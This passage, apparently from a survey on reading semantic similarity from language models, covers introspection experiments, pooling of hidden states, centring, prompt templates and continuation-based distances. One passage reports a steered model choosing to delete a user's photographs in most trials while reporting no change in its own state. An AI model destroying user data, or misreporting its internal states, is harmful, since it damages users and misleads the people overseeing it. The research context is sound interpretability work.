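Random guessing among the ten tokens would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy was below 10% with random vectors of the same size, so the models were not merely responding to the size of the change. The rates overstate how well models detect injections in general, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

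Zou and colleagues then traced the answer to two small groups of attention heads. They ran the model with and without an injection and swapped the outputs of chosen heads between the runs. A group of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers largely controlled whether the model named any token. One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped determine which one. When they combined gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one token with router-head outputs from a run with an injection at another, the models named the router heads' token in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' token in 3–5%.

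An answer that depends on where the change occurred is much more specific than a general sense that something is wrong. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly in one's own states is a form of introspection if the report depends on the state through an internal route and does not simply translate it into words. Singh and colleagues would also require a second-order representation, so the disagreement is partly about what "introspection" should mean. The more important limits for a readout are that naming a position is easier to explain than naming the content of a state, and that an injected vector is not a state that arose from reading a text.

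In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose products for fictional characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care about the noise and price of a washing machine. They also measured how well the model described these preferences, which they never trained it to do. Early in training, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its descriptions correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

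To test whether choices and descriptions shared a mechanism, researchers trained small sets of extra weights on top of the early and late versions, with one new character for each set. They scored how much each part of the extra weights contributed to choosing and to describing. The cosine similarity between the two lists of scores averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, the weights that mattered most for one task also did more to reproduce the behaviour on the other.

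All 32 accurate models were built on the late version and all 32 inaccurate ones on the early version, so the difference between the groups may reflect those starting points rather than accuracy. The groups' scores also overlap, so one can't tell from a single score whether a particular model's description comes from the process it describes. A model could even be what the paper calls a "correct confabulator", which arrives at the right description through an unrelated process.

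Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) provides the clearest case of a state that affects a model's behaviour but not its answers about that state. Ferrara injected a direction that earlier work had linked to descriptions of pain into three open models. In a control condition, each model read the reply that the injection had altered, but without the injection active, so that Ferrara could subtract what it could infer from the text alone. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the injection barely raised the rate at which they named the right emotion above the control rate. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model never named pain in 2,880 trials with an injection.

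A probe at the point where the report began still distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. After Ferrara trained a small set of extra weights, the smaller models also reported the injected state perfectly on new tasks. The state also affected behaviour. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16–29% with the sadness direction.

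The label "pain" may not fit the direction well. In a test of free completions, the direction produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but no words for physical pain. This makes the failure to name pain less surprising, but it does not explain why the unmodified 32-billion-parameter model generated only reports of no change. A report of no change is therefore poor evidence that a state is absent.

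### What a similarity answer would need

These experiments test three properties that are easy to confuse. The table illustrates each with a model that rates the dog and puppy sentences 4 out of 5.

| Property | What it would mean for the rating |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The rating agrees with how similarly the model represents the two sentences when it processes each alone. |
| Causal dependence | Changing how the model represents the sentences, without changing their words, would change the rating. |
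| Privileged access | The rating contains information about this model that an outsider could not get from the sentences or from similar models. |

A report can have one property without the others. Lindsey's model accepted "bread" as its own choice because of an injected state, so its answer depended causally on that state but was inaccurate. A rating based on common knowledge about puppies could be accurate without depending on the model's representation of either sentence. A report doesn't show privileged access if it relies on clues that are also available to others. Aoki and colleagues cite a test in which models reported their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. Models asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting, and another model could guess the temperature just as well from the prompt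 and the sentence.

To stand in for a prompt-free readout, a similarity answer must above all accurately reflect the states that the sentences produce without the question. For broad patterns, such as whether a model groups animals apart from tools, accuracy over many pairs may be enough. When a researcher wants to find where one model differs from others, it also matters whether the answer depends causally on the model's internal states, because an answer based on common knowledge will tend to be right where the model represents words in the usual way and wrong where it doesn't.

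Most similarity studies don't need privileged access. With an open model, a researcher can calculate the similarity of two hidden states directly, so the model's answer doesn't have to reveal anything otherwise hidden. Privileged access matters when a claim is about one particular model and that model's answers are the only evidence available, as with many commercial models. Song and colleagues compared near-identical models and found no sign of privileged access in their judgments of grammar.

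A model also does not need second-order representation, meaning a representation of its own states, to answer "How similar are these sentences?" It can answer by comparing the sentences. A sensible answer that disagrees with the hidden states is therefore not a failed self-report, because the question was about the sentences. The similarity rating becomes a claim about the model only when a researcher interprets it as one.

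Testing whether the rating depends causally on the similarity of the hidden states also requires a control. Almost any large change to the puppy sentence's states could alter the rating, because those states carry the sentence's meaning. An experiment could compare two changes of equal size, both made before the question begins. One would lower the cosine between the puppy sentence's vectors and those of the dog sentence, and the other would move the puppy sentence's vectors without changing that cosine. If the rating depends on the similarity, it should fall more after the first change.

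## What can be read from a single hidden-state vector?

The cosine between the dog and puppy sentences depends on which vector represents each sentence. Without a prompt, the usual choices are the last token's vector and the mean of all the token vectors, and neither produces cosines that agree well with human similarity ratings. With LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, *ReverseEOL* reports an average score on semantic textual similarity (STS) of 31.9 for the last token and 47.1 for the mean.

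Liu and colleagues also report results for a "last token" and a "mean token" (22.4 and 24.5 for Falcon-7B), but they got these by comparing the model's next-token probabilities, not its hidden states.

### Last token or average

Averaging a sentence's token vectors can obscure its meaning because the early vectors are computed without access to later tokens. "The dog ate the bone." and "The dog ate the postman." share their first four of six vectors, so their averages are similar even though only the second describes an attack.

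An average also loses information about how a text's token vectors vary. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) describes how averaging fails when two texts have similar averages but differently spread tokens. For example, a text with token vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) has the same average, (1, 1), as a text whose two token vectors are both (1, 1). The average is safer when different texts have clearly different averages and each text's token vectors lie close to that text's average.

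The last token's vector can draw on the whole sentence, but the model uses it to predict the next token. After a full stop, the next token may have little to do with the sentence's meaning. For example, "The" and "It" are likely to follow a sentence about a dog, a puppy or a bank.

A hidden-state vector can hold information that cosine similarity misses. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, a program compared the last-token vector of an exam question with the vectors of the possible answers and picked the closest by cosine. Two small models were right 25.8% and 27.0% of the time, where guessing gives 25.0%. Small networks trained on the same vectors raised both to about 33%. That accuracy is still modest, since always picking the option that was most often correct in training gives 28.1%.

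Training also makes the choice between the last token and the mean less important. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that sentiment probes did slightly better with the mean in all three models tested. The advantage was at most 0.015 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was not statistically significant.

### What the last layer is for

*Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) looks for the point where a model switches from processing its input to forming a prediction. Haim and McNamee gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters problems such as "Two months from January is". At each layer, they pushed either the hidden state at "January" towards that of another month or the final token's hidden state towards one that normally leads to another answer. Changing the state at "January"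 affected the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while changing the final token's state affected it mainly in the last third. The switch was sharp and also appeared in problems about weekdays and clock times.

They then measured the angles between hidden states in passages from Wikipedia and compared these angles with the differences between the model's next-token probabilities. At the full stops that ended the passages, the two measures agreed more closely in deeper layers. At other tokens near the end, the angles were unrelated to the predictions in early layers but clearly related to them in the last third of the layers.

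The way a model computes its output helps to explain why. If h is the last hidden state, ‖h‖ its length, ĥ its direction and W the matrix that turns it into a score for every token, then, ignoring some details,

p(next token) = softmax(W h) = softmax(‖h‖ W ĥ)

The softmax function turns token scores into probabilities. The vector's direction, ĥ, determines which tokens score highest, while its length only affects how concentrated the probabilities are. The cosine similarity between the last-layer vectors at two full stops therefore largely measures whether the model predicts similar next tokens. It can be high for two sentences with different meanings because a new sentence is likely to begin the same way after both.

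Zhu and colleagues trace much of this change to the last step. Each layer moves information between positions, then transforms each position's vector separately in a component called an MLP. In the last five layers of a Qwen model, most steps barely changed a vector's direction, with cosines above 0.9 between the vectors before and after the step, but at the final MLP the cosine fell below 0.3. There, the vector's cosine with the output weights of the predicted word rose from around 0 to as much as 0.5. Zhu and colleagues recommend leaving out the final MLP when using the model's vectors for search.

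Their evidence that the final MLP damages meaning is weaker. The average cosine between 250 pairs of synonyms fell from about 0.94 to 0.87 at that step. But if the cosine between unrelated words fell even more, synonyms would stand out more clearly. Measuring unrelated words the same way would show whether the step erases distinctions of meaning.

### Do middle layers represent meaning better?

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied how semantic geometry differs from output-driven geometry in small models trained on artificial languages. In the simplest language, an input names a shade and a shape, such as "dark red small circle", and the model has to answer with the label "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight labels.

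The researchers used RSA to compare the models' vectors with two ideal tables. In the semantic table, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share, so a red circle is more similar to a red square than to a blue star. In the label table, only inputs with the same label are similar, and a red circle is equally dissimilar to a red square and a blue star.

Early in training, the last-layer vectors resembled the semantic table, but with enough capacity and training they moved towards the label table. Label-driven geometry was generally strongest near the output, while semantic structure could remain visible in earlier and middle layers. These models were trained on 800 examples for up to 10,000 passes, and large language models may never reach that extreme. Still, the experiment offers a reason why a last layer could discard similarities that earlier layers keep.

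*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) found a related pattern with pairs of translated sentences in artificial languages. The two sentences' vectors were not very similar near the input, became most similar in the middle layers, and became less similar again as the model returned to language-specific rules for predicting the next token.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) cites a comparison by Skean and colleagues on 32 embedding tasks, in which the intermediate layers of large models also often gave better features than the last layer.

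But the best layer to read varies. In the medical study, small networks trained on one model's vectors were right 47.1% of the time using the last layer and 37.0% using a layer halfway up, with the same question-and-answer prompt. Schiekiera and colleagues found that hidden states matched forced-choice answers best in early to middle layers when the noun appeared in a question about its meaning or in task instructions. When they averaged over natural sentences, the best match was in later layers. *ReverseEOL* reads layer 27 of 32 for LLaMA-2-7B and the second-to-last layer for all other models.

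Choosing the layer with the highest STS result also changes what the readout measures. It selects the layer whose similarity scores best match human ratings, which may not be the layer that most affects the model's output. A researcher should at least choose the layer on one set of sentence pairs and report the result on another.

### Shared directions and centring

Even at a well-chosen layer, cosines can mislead because all the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Researchers call this *anisotropy* and often measure it as the average cosine between random inputs, as *Scaling Language-Centric Omnimodal Representation Learning* (2025) does. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found an extreme case in Mamba, an autoregressive model that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The final summaries of ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999, compared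 with 0.453 for the model's token outputs averaged over each sentence.

The usual remedy is *centring*, which subtracts the average vector of many texts before calculating cosines. An invented example shows how this can change the order of the pairs. Suppose the vectors are

dog = (10, 1, 0), puppy = (10, 4, 1), bank = (10, 0, 1)

and the average over a large collection of texts is (10, 0, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, 4, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The last column of the table subtracts the average of just these three sentences instead.

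| Pair | Raw cosine | Centred on many texts | Centred on these three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, puppy | 0.96 | 0.97 | −0.80 |
| Dog, bank | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Puppy, bank | 0.93 | 0.24 | −0.94 |

Before centring, the dog sentence is closest to the bank sentence. The large first entry makes all three cosines high, and they differ mostly because the puppy vector lies further from the average. After centring on many texts, the dog and puppy vectors point in almost the same direction and become the closest pair. Centring on only the three sentences makes the dog and bank vectors the closest pair again, because much of that average comes from the puppy sentence itself. Researchers therefore have to report which texts they averaged.

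*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that a model's fixed vectors for the words in its vocabulary spread almost evenly around their mean. Most of their anisotropy, the appearance of lying in a narrow cone, therefore comes from a shift common to all the vectors. This supports centring, which subtracts the mean to remove that shift, though the finding may not carry over fully to hidden states.

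Subtracting the average may not be enough. A 2018 method by Mu and Viswanath, described in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), also removes the few directions along which word vectors vary most, because these reflected how common a word is rather than what it means. In autoregressive models, anisotropy peaks in the middle layers, according to work cited in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. Centring may therefore matter most in these layers, which often do best on benchmarks.

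Even after centring, the cosine depends on how the model scales its hidden states, because *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) found that rescalings that leave a model's behaviour unchanged still degrade similarity measures based on activations.

### Averaging over natural contexts

For a single word, a researcher can average over many uses instead of many tokens, as Schiekiera and colleagues did with natural sentences. This reduces the influence of any one sentence. But a noun near the start of a sentence has little text before it, so its vector contains almost nothing about how the sentence uses it. Averaging also mixes the meanings of an ambiguous word, so the vector for "bank" will combine its money and river meanings in proportions that depend on the chosen sentences.

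The method is hard to extend to whole sentences. A sentence such as "The dog ate the bone." may never occur in a collection of natural text, and if a researcher writes a paragraph around it, the vector partly represents the paragraph.

### Averaging over generated text

A model can also generate further text itself. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model write 128 tokens about each of 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over those tokens and compared the result with a separate vision model's vectors for the images. If the vision model produces similar vectors for two images, a good representation should place their captions close together.

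They measured agreement with *centred kernel alignment*, which, like RSA, compares two tables of similarities over the same items. A score of 1 means the tables match, and unrelated tables score about 0. The average over generated tokens scored 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the average over the input. No single generated token scored above 0.291.

Another test measured what share of a caption's ten nearest neighbours were also among its image's ten nearest neighbours. About 1% would overlap by chance.

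| Vector | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|
| Mean over generated text | 12.1% |
| Mean over the caption | 7.8% |
| Last token of the caption | 6.2% |
| Last generated token | 2.9% |

The last generated token was the worst choice, so generation helps only if the researcher averages over the generated tokens. The last position may concern only one detail of the scene, or only grammar, while averaging combines what different positions contain. The scores varied very little across five random samples, even though the wording of the generated text changed.

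Vectors from the input also agreed best with the images at middle layers, while vectors from generated text did best at late layers. Wang and colleagues do not establish why. One possibility is that each late-layer vector mostly reflects the next word, and the words in a long description together contain much information about the scene. Averaging over all layers worked about as well as using the best single layer, so it can be used to avoid choosing one.

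The researchers tested this recipe with a prompt, beginning each input with "Imagine what it would look like to see:" followed by the caption. The input and the generated text shared this prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the difference between them. But generation might help less if the model continued the bare caption, particularly since the model was prompted for a visual description and the comparison is with images.

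Generation also adds information that the caption doesn't state. For a caption about the closed Poolbeg power station, the Qwen model correctly placed it in Dublin and added that it probably burned gas, while another model, OLMo, placed it in Ontario. When Qwen processed OLMo's texts, agreement with the images first rose and then fell as more tokens were included in the average. Wang and colleagues suggest that later tokens conflicted with what Qwen had learned. The averaged vector therefore represents the caption together with what the model goes on to write about it. A researcher may want this, but it takes 128 generation steps instead of one pass through the text.

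### Other readouts that leave the model unchanged

Some models have internal values besides hidden states that can be read out. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router gives each expert a weight that determines how much it contributes at each token. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, joined the router weights from all layers at the last token into one vector. For DeepSeekMoE-16B, which has 64 experts in each of 28 layers, the vector has about 1,800 numbers.

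Similarities based on these weights had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with those based on hidden states. The two readouts also made different mistakes. Among the sentence pairs that at least one of them ranked badly, the other usually got more than half right. Li and Zhou therefore added the two cosines, giving the second a weight α:

similarity = cos(hidden states) + α cos(routing weights)

The sum did better than hidden states alone on all six kinds of task tested. A person can see which experts processed a sentence but has no description of what each expert does.

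*Beyond Speedup* (2026) pooled the vectors that attention heads store for each token and reuse when processing later tokens. Like the entries of a hidden-state vector, the entries of these vectors have no labels. The pooled vectors performed far worse than those from a trained embedding model but were still useful for some classification tasks.

*Sparse autoencoders* are much easier to inspect. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one to rewrite each hidden state x of Llama 3.3 70B as a longer list of features a, from which it could approximately rebuild the original:

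a = σ(W₁x + b₁), x ≈ W₂a + b₂

Here σ is a simple function applied to each entry. Training penalises active features, so most are zero for any given token, and the rest tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. To turn a document into one vector, Jiang and colleagues took each feature's highest value over all tokens. If the dog and puppy sentences both activate a feature labelled "mentions of dogs", a person can see one reason for their similarity. That person can also remove irrelevant features, such as those for tone, and compare the sentences again.

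The labels need checking because a language model wrote each one after seeing ten phrases that activated the feature and ten that didn't, and Jiang and colleagues sometimes had to relabel features. In tests on datasets with known differences in film genre or tone, the five features that differed most scored 0.75 and 0.8 out of 1 for matching the true difference. The autoencoder also needs its own training, so its features may not match how the model divides up its information, as with probes.

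| Readout | Added training | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token or mean vector | None | Distances between texts |
| Mean over generated text | None | Distances and the generated text |
| Routing weights | None | Which experts contributed, without labels |
| Stored attention vectors | None | Distances between texts |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | An autoencoder and its labels | A labelled list of features |

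### Asking for the meaning in one word

PromptEOL, which is training-free but not prompt-free, gets around the last token's role in prediction by making the prediction itself a summary. It puts the text into the template

This sentence: "[text]" means in one word:"

and takes the hidden state at the final quotation mark. The model is about to produce a single word for the sentence's meaning, so the vector that serves this prediction has to contain something about that meaning.

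With LLaMA-2-7B, the template raises the average STS result from 31.9 for the plain last token to 74.9. But its results vary between models, and Liu and colleagues list two more sizes of OPT in addition to the two models compared earlier.

| Model | Average STS result |
|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 73.2 |
| OPT-13B | 71.9 |
| OPT-66B | 68.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 65.6 |

The largest OPT model did worst of the three, although it has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. Liu and colleagues conclude that prompt-based methods are brittle and need tuning for each model. But the later result for LLaMA-2-7B is much higher than their result for LLaMA-13B, which suggests that the choice of layer or other details may explain some of the gap between OPT and LLaMA.

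The template leaves another problem in place, because the words in the sentence still cannot draw on later words. *ReverseEOL* addresses this by running the sentence a second time with its words in reverse order. For the dog sentence, the second input contains "bone the ate dog The", and the template tells the model that the sentence is reversed. Now the state at "dog" can include information about the bone. The final vector is the average of the two:

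e = ½ (e_forward + e_reversed)

| Method, with LLaMA-2-7B | Average STS result |
|---|---|
| Mean over tokens | 47.06 |
| PromptEOL | 74.88 |
| Eight different prompts combined | 77.95 |
| PromptEOL with reversal | 78.69 |
| Best prompt with reversal | 79.85 |

Not every pair of prompts produces the same benefit when averaged. Combining PromptEOL with a prompt that mentions step-by-step thinking scored 76.79, lower than the 77.23 that the second prompt scored alone. Used by itself, the reversed sentence did worse than the normal one but much better than a random shuffle, so the model could still extract some of its meaning. These controls support the claim that reversal adds information that the forward order lacks.

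Reversal also raised PromptEOL's average from 44.57 to 49.91 over 32 datasets for search, classification and similar tasks. On STS, the best result is higher than the 76.3 that Liu and colleagues list for SimCSE-BERT, an older encoder trained contrastively. But training-free prompting generally still performs well below fine-tuned embedding models, according to *PromptEmbedder* (2026).

### What the template adds

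A template can help by bringing information about the sentence to the position where the researcher reads the vector, and by selecting which aspect of the sentence matters there.

Li and Zhou provide direct evidence of selection. They ran the same sentence pairs through nine prompts, which asked for the meaning in one word, the style, sentiment, tone, grammatical structure and so on. Similarity scores from any two prompts had an average rank correlation of only 0.52. Routing weights were somewhat more consistent across prompts, at 0.63. This could happen with the dog and bank sentences, which have little in common in meaning but are both grammatically simple. A prompt that asks about grammar should therefore make their vectors more alike.

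Even a prompt that asks for the meaning of an input can be too vague. When Zhu and colleagues asked models for one-word summaries of images and text, the models often produced vague words such as "Self" or "Searching". They improved the summaries by describing the search task in the prompt and telling the model not to use function words. This helped partly because it specified which aspect of the input to represent.

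The medical study suggests that a template can also make information easier to extract. With everything else the same, small networks trained on one model's plain last-token vectors reached 37.5% accuracy on validation questions, and those trained on vectors from a one-word template reached 50.1%. The networks could have learned to use any information in the plain vectors, so the template probably changed more than the directions that dominate a cosine. But the template for questions ended with "is answered in one word", so the model may have begun to answer the question. If it did, the vector contained the result of that extra processing as well as what the plain text had already produced.

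A semantic textual similarity (STS) result can't separate these effects. The human raters judged the overall meaning of each pair, and a template that asks for the meaning directs the model to that too. The template could therefore raise the score a lot even if the plain text's hidden states already contained everything needed. Liu and colleagues saw a similar rise when they added prompts to their continuation method.

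## How can a text be represented by its possible continuations?

PromptEOL gets a useful vector by changing what the model is about to predict. Liu and colleagues instead leave the input unchanged and represent a text by the scores the model gives to every possible continuation, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a layer or a position. A person can also read the continuations that make two texts similar or different.

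### Scoring a continuation

The probability of a whole continuation shrinks quickly with length. For example, 20 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each have a joint probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. To put long and short continuations on the same scale, Liu and colleagues use the geometric mean. For a text s and a continuation t with tokens a₁ … aₘ, the score is

M(t | s) = [p(a₁ | s) × p(a₂ | s a₁) × … × p(aₘ | s a₁ … aₘ₋₁)]^(1/m)

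The 20 tokens in the example get a score of 0.3. The logarithm of the score is the average log probability per token, here about −1.2. A log score closer to zero means that the model assigns the continuation a higher probability per token.

A text s is represented by the function M_s, which gives the score of every possible string t as a continuation of s. This function contains everything about how the model would continue s, because the scores of t and of t plus one more token determine that token's probability. So if two texts have the same function, the model is equally likely to continue either one with any given string.

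This condition is much stricter than having the same meaning. A model will usually continue "The dog ate the bone." in English and its French translation in French, so the two functions differ greatly. Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in LLaVA, which generally describes an image but continues a caption.

Nobody can write the function out in full, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of the open model OLMo's, allows 10¹⁰⁰ 20-token continuations. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate distances between functions from a small sample of continuations, which they call trajectories.

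### The distance between two texts

The distance between texts u and v is the average gap between their log scores:

d(u, v) = E |log M(t | u) − log M(t | v)|

Half of the continuations t come from u and half from v. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Sample 20 continuations of u, stopping each one at 20 tokens or when the model ends the text.
2. Sample 20 continuations of v in the same way.
3. Score all 40 continuations after u, and again after v.
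4. For each continuation, take the absolute difference between the two log scores, then average the 40 differences.

The table shows a smaller example, with two continuations per text and new invented scores. Here u is "The dog ate the bone." and v is "The puppy chewed the bone."

| Continuation | Sampled after | Log score after u | Log score after v | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Then it fell asleep. | u (dog) | −1.2 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
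| Nobody tried to stop it. | u (dog) | −1.5 | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| It was only ten weeks old. | v (puppy) | −1.7 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
| Its new teeth were coming in. | v (puppy) | −1.5 | −1.2 | 0.3 |

The gaps add up to 1.0, so the distance is 0.25. A gap of 0.25 means that the average token is about 1.3 times as probable after one text as after the other. As the table shows, the two continuations about a young animal account for most of the distance.

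An unrelated text produces much larger gaps. "Then it fell asleep." might have a log score of −1.2 after the dog sentence but −2.9 after "The bank raised its rates." "Mortgages will cost more." might score −3.1 after the dog sentence but −1.4 after the bank sentence. If the average gap is 1.6, a typical token is about five times as probable after one text as after the other.

The result varies between runs because the continuations are random. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 40 has a standard error of about 0.03. An error of that size is small compared with the difference between 0.25 and 1.6, but it can change the order of two pairs that are almost equally similar.

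### Why simpler comparisons fail

Using continuations of only one token would take less compute, but it would mostly compare how the next sentence begins, as does the cosine between last-layer vectors at two full stops. The difference between the dog and bank sentences often appears only after the first token, as in "The vet" and "The lender".

Another shortcut, scoring similarity by how probable v is as a continuation of u, is unreliable because people rarely follow a sentence with a paraphrase of it. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, give the example "I have two cats." A natural next sentence is "One is orange.", which adds information. "I have a cat." is closer in meaning but a strange thing to add. Likewise, "Then it fell asleep." is more likely to follow the dog sentence than "The puppy chewed the bone.", though its meaning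 is quite different.

The shortcut also compares scores for different strings, and a common sentence such as "I don't know." can score well after almost anything. The trajectory distance avoids this problem by scoring the same string after two texts, so the string's general probability largely cancels out. Comparing minimal pairs in grammar works for a similar reason.

### Link to KL divergence

Statisticians usually compare two probability distributions with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. The divergence from text u to text v is the average of log p(t | u) − log p(t | v) over continuations t sampled after u, where p is the probability of the whole continuation. The divergence from v to u is usually different, so researchers often add the two to get a symmetric measure.

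If every continuation has m tokens, log M is log p divided by m, and so

[KL(u‖v) + KL(v‖u)] / 2m = ½ Eᵤ[log M(t | u) − log M(t | v)] + ½ Eᵥ[log M(t | v) − log M(t | u)]

Here Eᵤ and Eᵥ are averages over continuations sampled after u and after v. The trajectory distance is the same expression with absolute values around the differences. In the table, every continuation scores higher after the text that produced it, so both formulas give 0.25. If the two scores for "Nobody tried to stop it." were swapped, its gap would count as −0.1 in the symmetrised divergence, which would fall to 0.20. The trajectory distance would stay at 0.25. Liu and colleagues also tried a symmetrised divergence, calculated from rescaled scores, and it agreed with human ratings almost as well as the trajectory distance did.

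Neither measure is a distance in the strict mathematical sense, which requires that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose only two tokens can follow a text. Their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 after u, 0.5 and 0.5 after v, and 0.01 and 0.99 after w. The trajectory distance from u to w is 4.60 directly, but only 3.01 when going through v. This happens because each pair of texts is compared on its own set of continuations. Some ways of drawing a map of sentences require a strict distance, though ranking pairs by similarity doesn't. Scoring all texts on one fixed set of continuations would solve the problem, but Liu and colleagues found that this lowers agreement with human ratings.

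### Older forms of the idea

Computer scientists have long described the state of a simple machine by what can still follow. For example, a machine might read strings of the letters a and b and accept those with an even number of a's. After either "ab" or "bba", the endings that lead to acceptance are those with an odd number of a's. The machine can treat these two beginnings as identical, and it needs only two states, one for an odd number of a's so far and one for an even number. In automata theory, the smallest machine for a set of acceptable strings has one state for each group of beginnings that have the same acceptable endings.

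Liu and colleagues replace "acceptable" and "unacceptable" with a score. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) describe meanings directly as groups of texts with the same distribution of continuations. In practice, two different texts hardly ever have exactly the same scores, so almost every group would contain a single text. The distance between two texts is more useful because it measures how close they come to being interchangeable.

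The connection with automata also explains why Liu and colleagues call their representation canonical. Any machine that reads tokens and outputs scores can be mapped into the space of functions from continuations to scores, consistently with its behaviour, in exactly one way. But this result doesn't determine how to score a continuation or compare two functions. Liu and colleagues chose the geometric mean for scoring and the absolute difference in logs for comparison, the latter partly because of its results on a validation set of human ratings.

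The other source is the distributional hypothesis. Methods such as word2vec, from 2013, collect statistics about the contexts in which words appear and compress them into vectors. This is hard for whole sentences, because most sentences never occur twice. But a language model can estimate what would follow even a new sentence.

In *An enriched category theory of language*, Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021) proposed defining a text's meaning by the probabilities of all the longer texts that contain it. In *Directed Metric Structures arising in Large Language Models*, Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2024) turn these probabilities into one-way distances. The distance from a text to a longer text is the negative logarithm of the probability of extending the first into the second. Because the probabilities of successive extensions multiply, the distances add.

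Gaubert and Vlassopoulos cite the trajectory results as experimental evidence for their theory, but note that the experiments used a slight variation of it. In the theory, an extension includes the original text. If extensions can only add words at the end, the dog and puppy sentences have no extensions in common, since one set begins with "The dog" and the other with "The puppy". Liu and colleagues instead remove the original text and score only what comes after it, which makes the sentences comparable.

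### Could a vector hold the same information?

A vector may be able to approximate a function over all continuations, even though the function looks far richer. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built tables with a row for each text and columns for possible continuations. The entries were the model's scores for likely next tokens after the text followed by the continuation. They sampled up to 10,000 texts and 10,000 continuations at a time.

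These tables had approximately *low rank*, meaning that a few numbers per text and per continuation are enough to rebuild the entries fairly well:

log p(t | s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(t)

Here φ(s) is a vector that depends only on the text, and ψ(t) is a vector that depends only on the continuation. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) explains that if the rank were exactly d, there would be d texts whose rows could be combined to give the row of any other text. For a single next token, a relation like this follows from the way models compute their output. Golowich and colleagues also found it for longer continuations, where the design of the output layer does not guarantee it. The pattern was absent at the start of training but emerged early.

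They also used the pattern to generate text. They wrote the row for a target prompt as a weighted combination of the rows for unrelated or even nonsensical prompts. By combining the model's outputs for those prompts, they could produce coherent continuations of the target without giving it to the model at that stage.

The result makes the two kinds of prompt-free readout less distinct, because a researcher could in principle compress a text's continuation scores into a vector without losing much. This vector need not match the hidden state at any particular layer and position. The result also qualifies the claim by Liu and colleagues that vectors are ill-suited to one-way relations such as entailment. Cosine similarity can't represent such relations because it is the same in both directions, but a vector that approximates all the continuation scores could be used to approximate any test based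 on them.

### Combining and containing meanings

Functions over the same continuations can be combined. Liu and colleagues use the minimum and the maximum of two scores:

(M_u ∧ M_v)(t) = min(M_u(t), M_v(t))

(M_u ∨ M_v)(t) = max(M_u(t), M_v(t))

If every score were 0 or 1, the minimum would be 1 only for continuations that fit after both texts, and the maximum would be 1 only for those that fit after at least one. The minimum therefore works like "and", and the maximum like "or". Bradley and colleagues derive the same operations in their theory, where the minimum for "red" and "blue" is above zero only for texts that contain both words.

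The minimum can also be used to define containment. If every continuation scores at least as high after u as after v, then v's function is contained in u's, and the minimum of the two is v's function. Two different functions from a language model cannot satisfy this exactly. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 after either text, so if some tokens are more probable after u, others must be less probable. Liu and colleagues therefore compare how close each function is to the minimum.

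### The entailment test

One sentence *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" entails "A dog is barking", but not the other way round. Under the entailment test, u entails v if the minimum is closer to v's function than to u's. Otherwise, v entails u.

For the four continuations in the table, the lower log scores are −1.4, −1.6, −1.7 and −1.5.

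| | Gaps from the minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to v (puppy) | 0, 0, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.175 |
| Distance to u (dog) | 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.075 |

The minimum is closer to u, so by this test v ("the puppy chewed the bone") entails u ("the dog ate the bone"). This is only partly right, because a puppy is a dog, but chewing a bone is not the same as eating it.

The rule always returns exactly one direction of entailment, even for paraphrases, which entail each other, and for contradictory or unrelated sentences, where neither entails the other. For two identical texts, both distances are zero and the rule returns "v entails u" by default. Liu and colleagues used it only on pairs that people had already labelled as entailment, so it only had to determine the direction. Finding entailments among arbitrary pairs would first require another test to establish whether either text entails the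 other.

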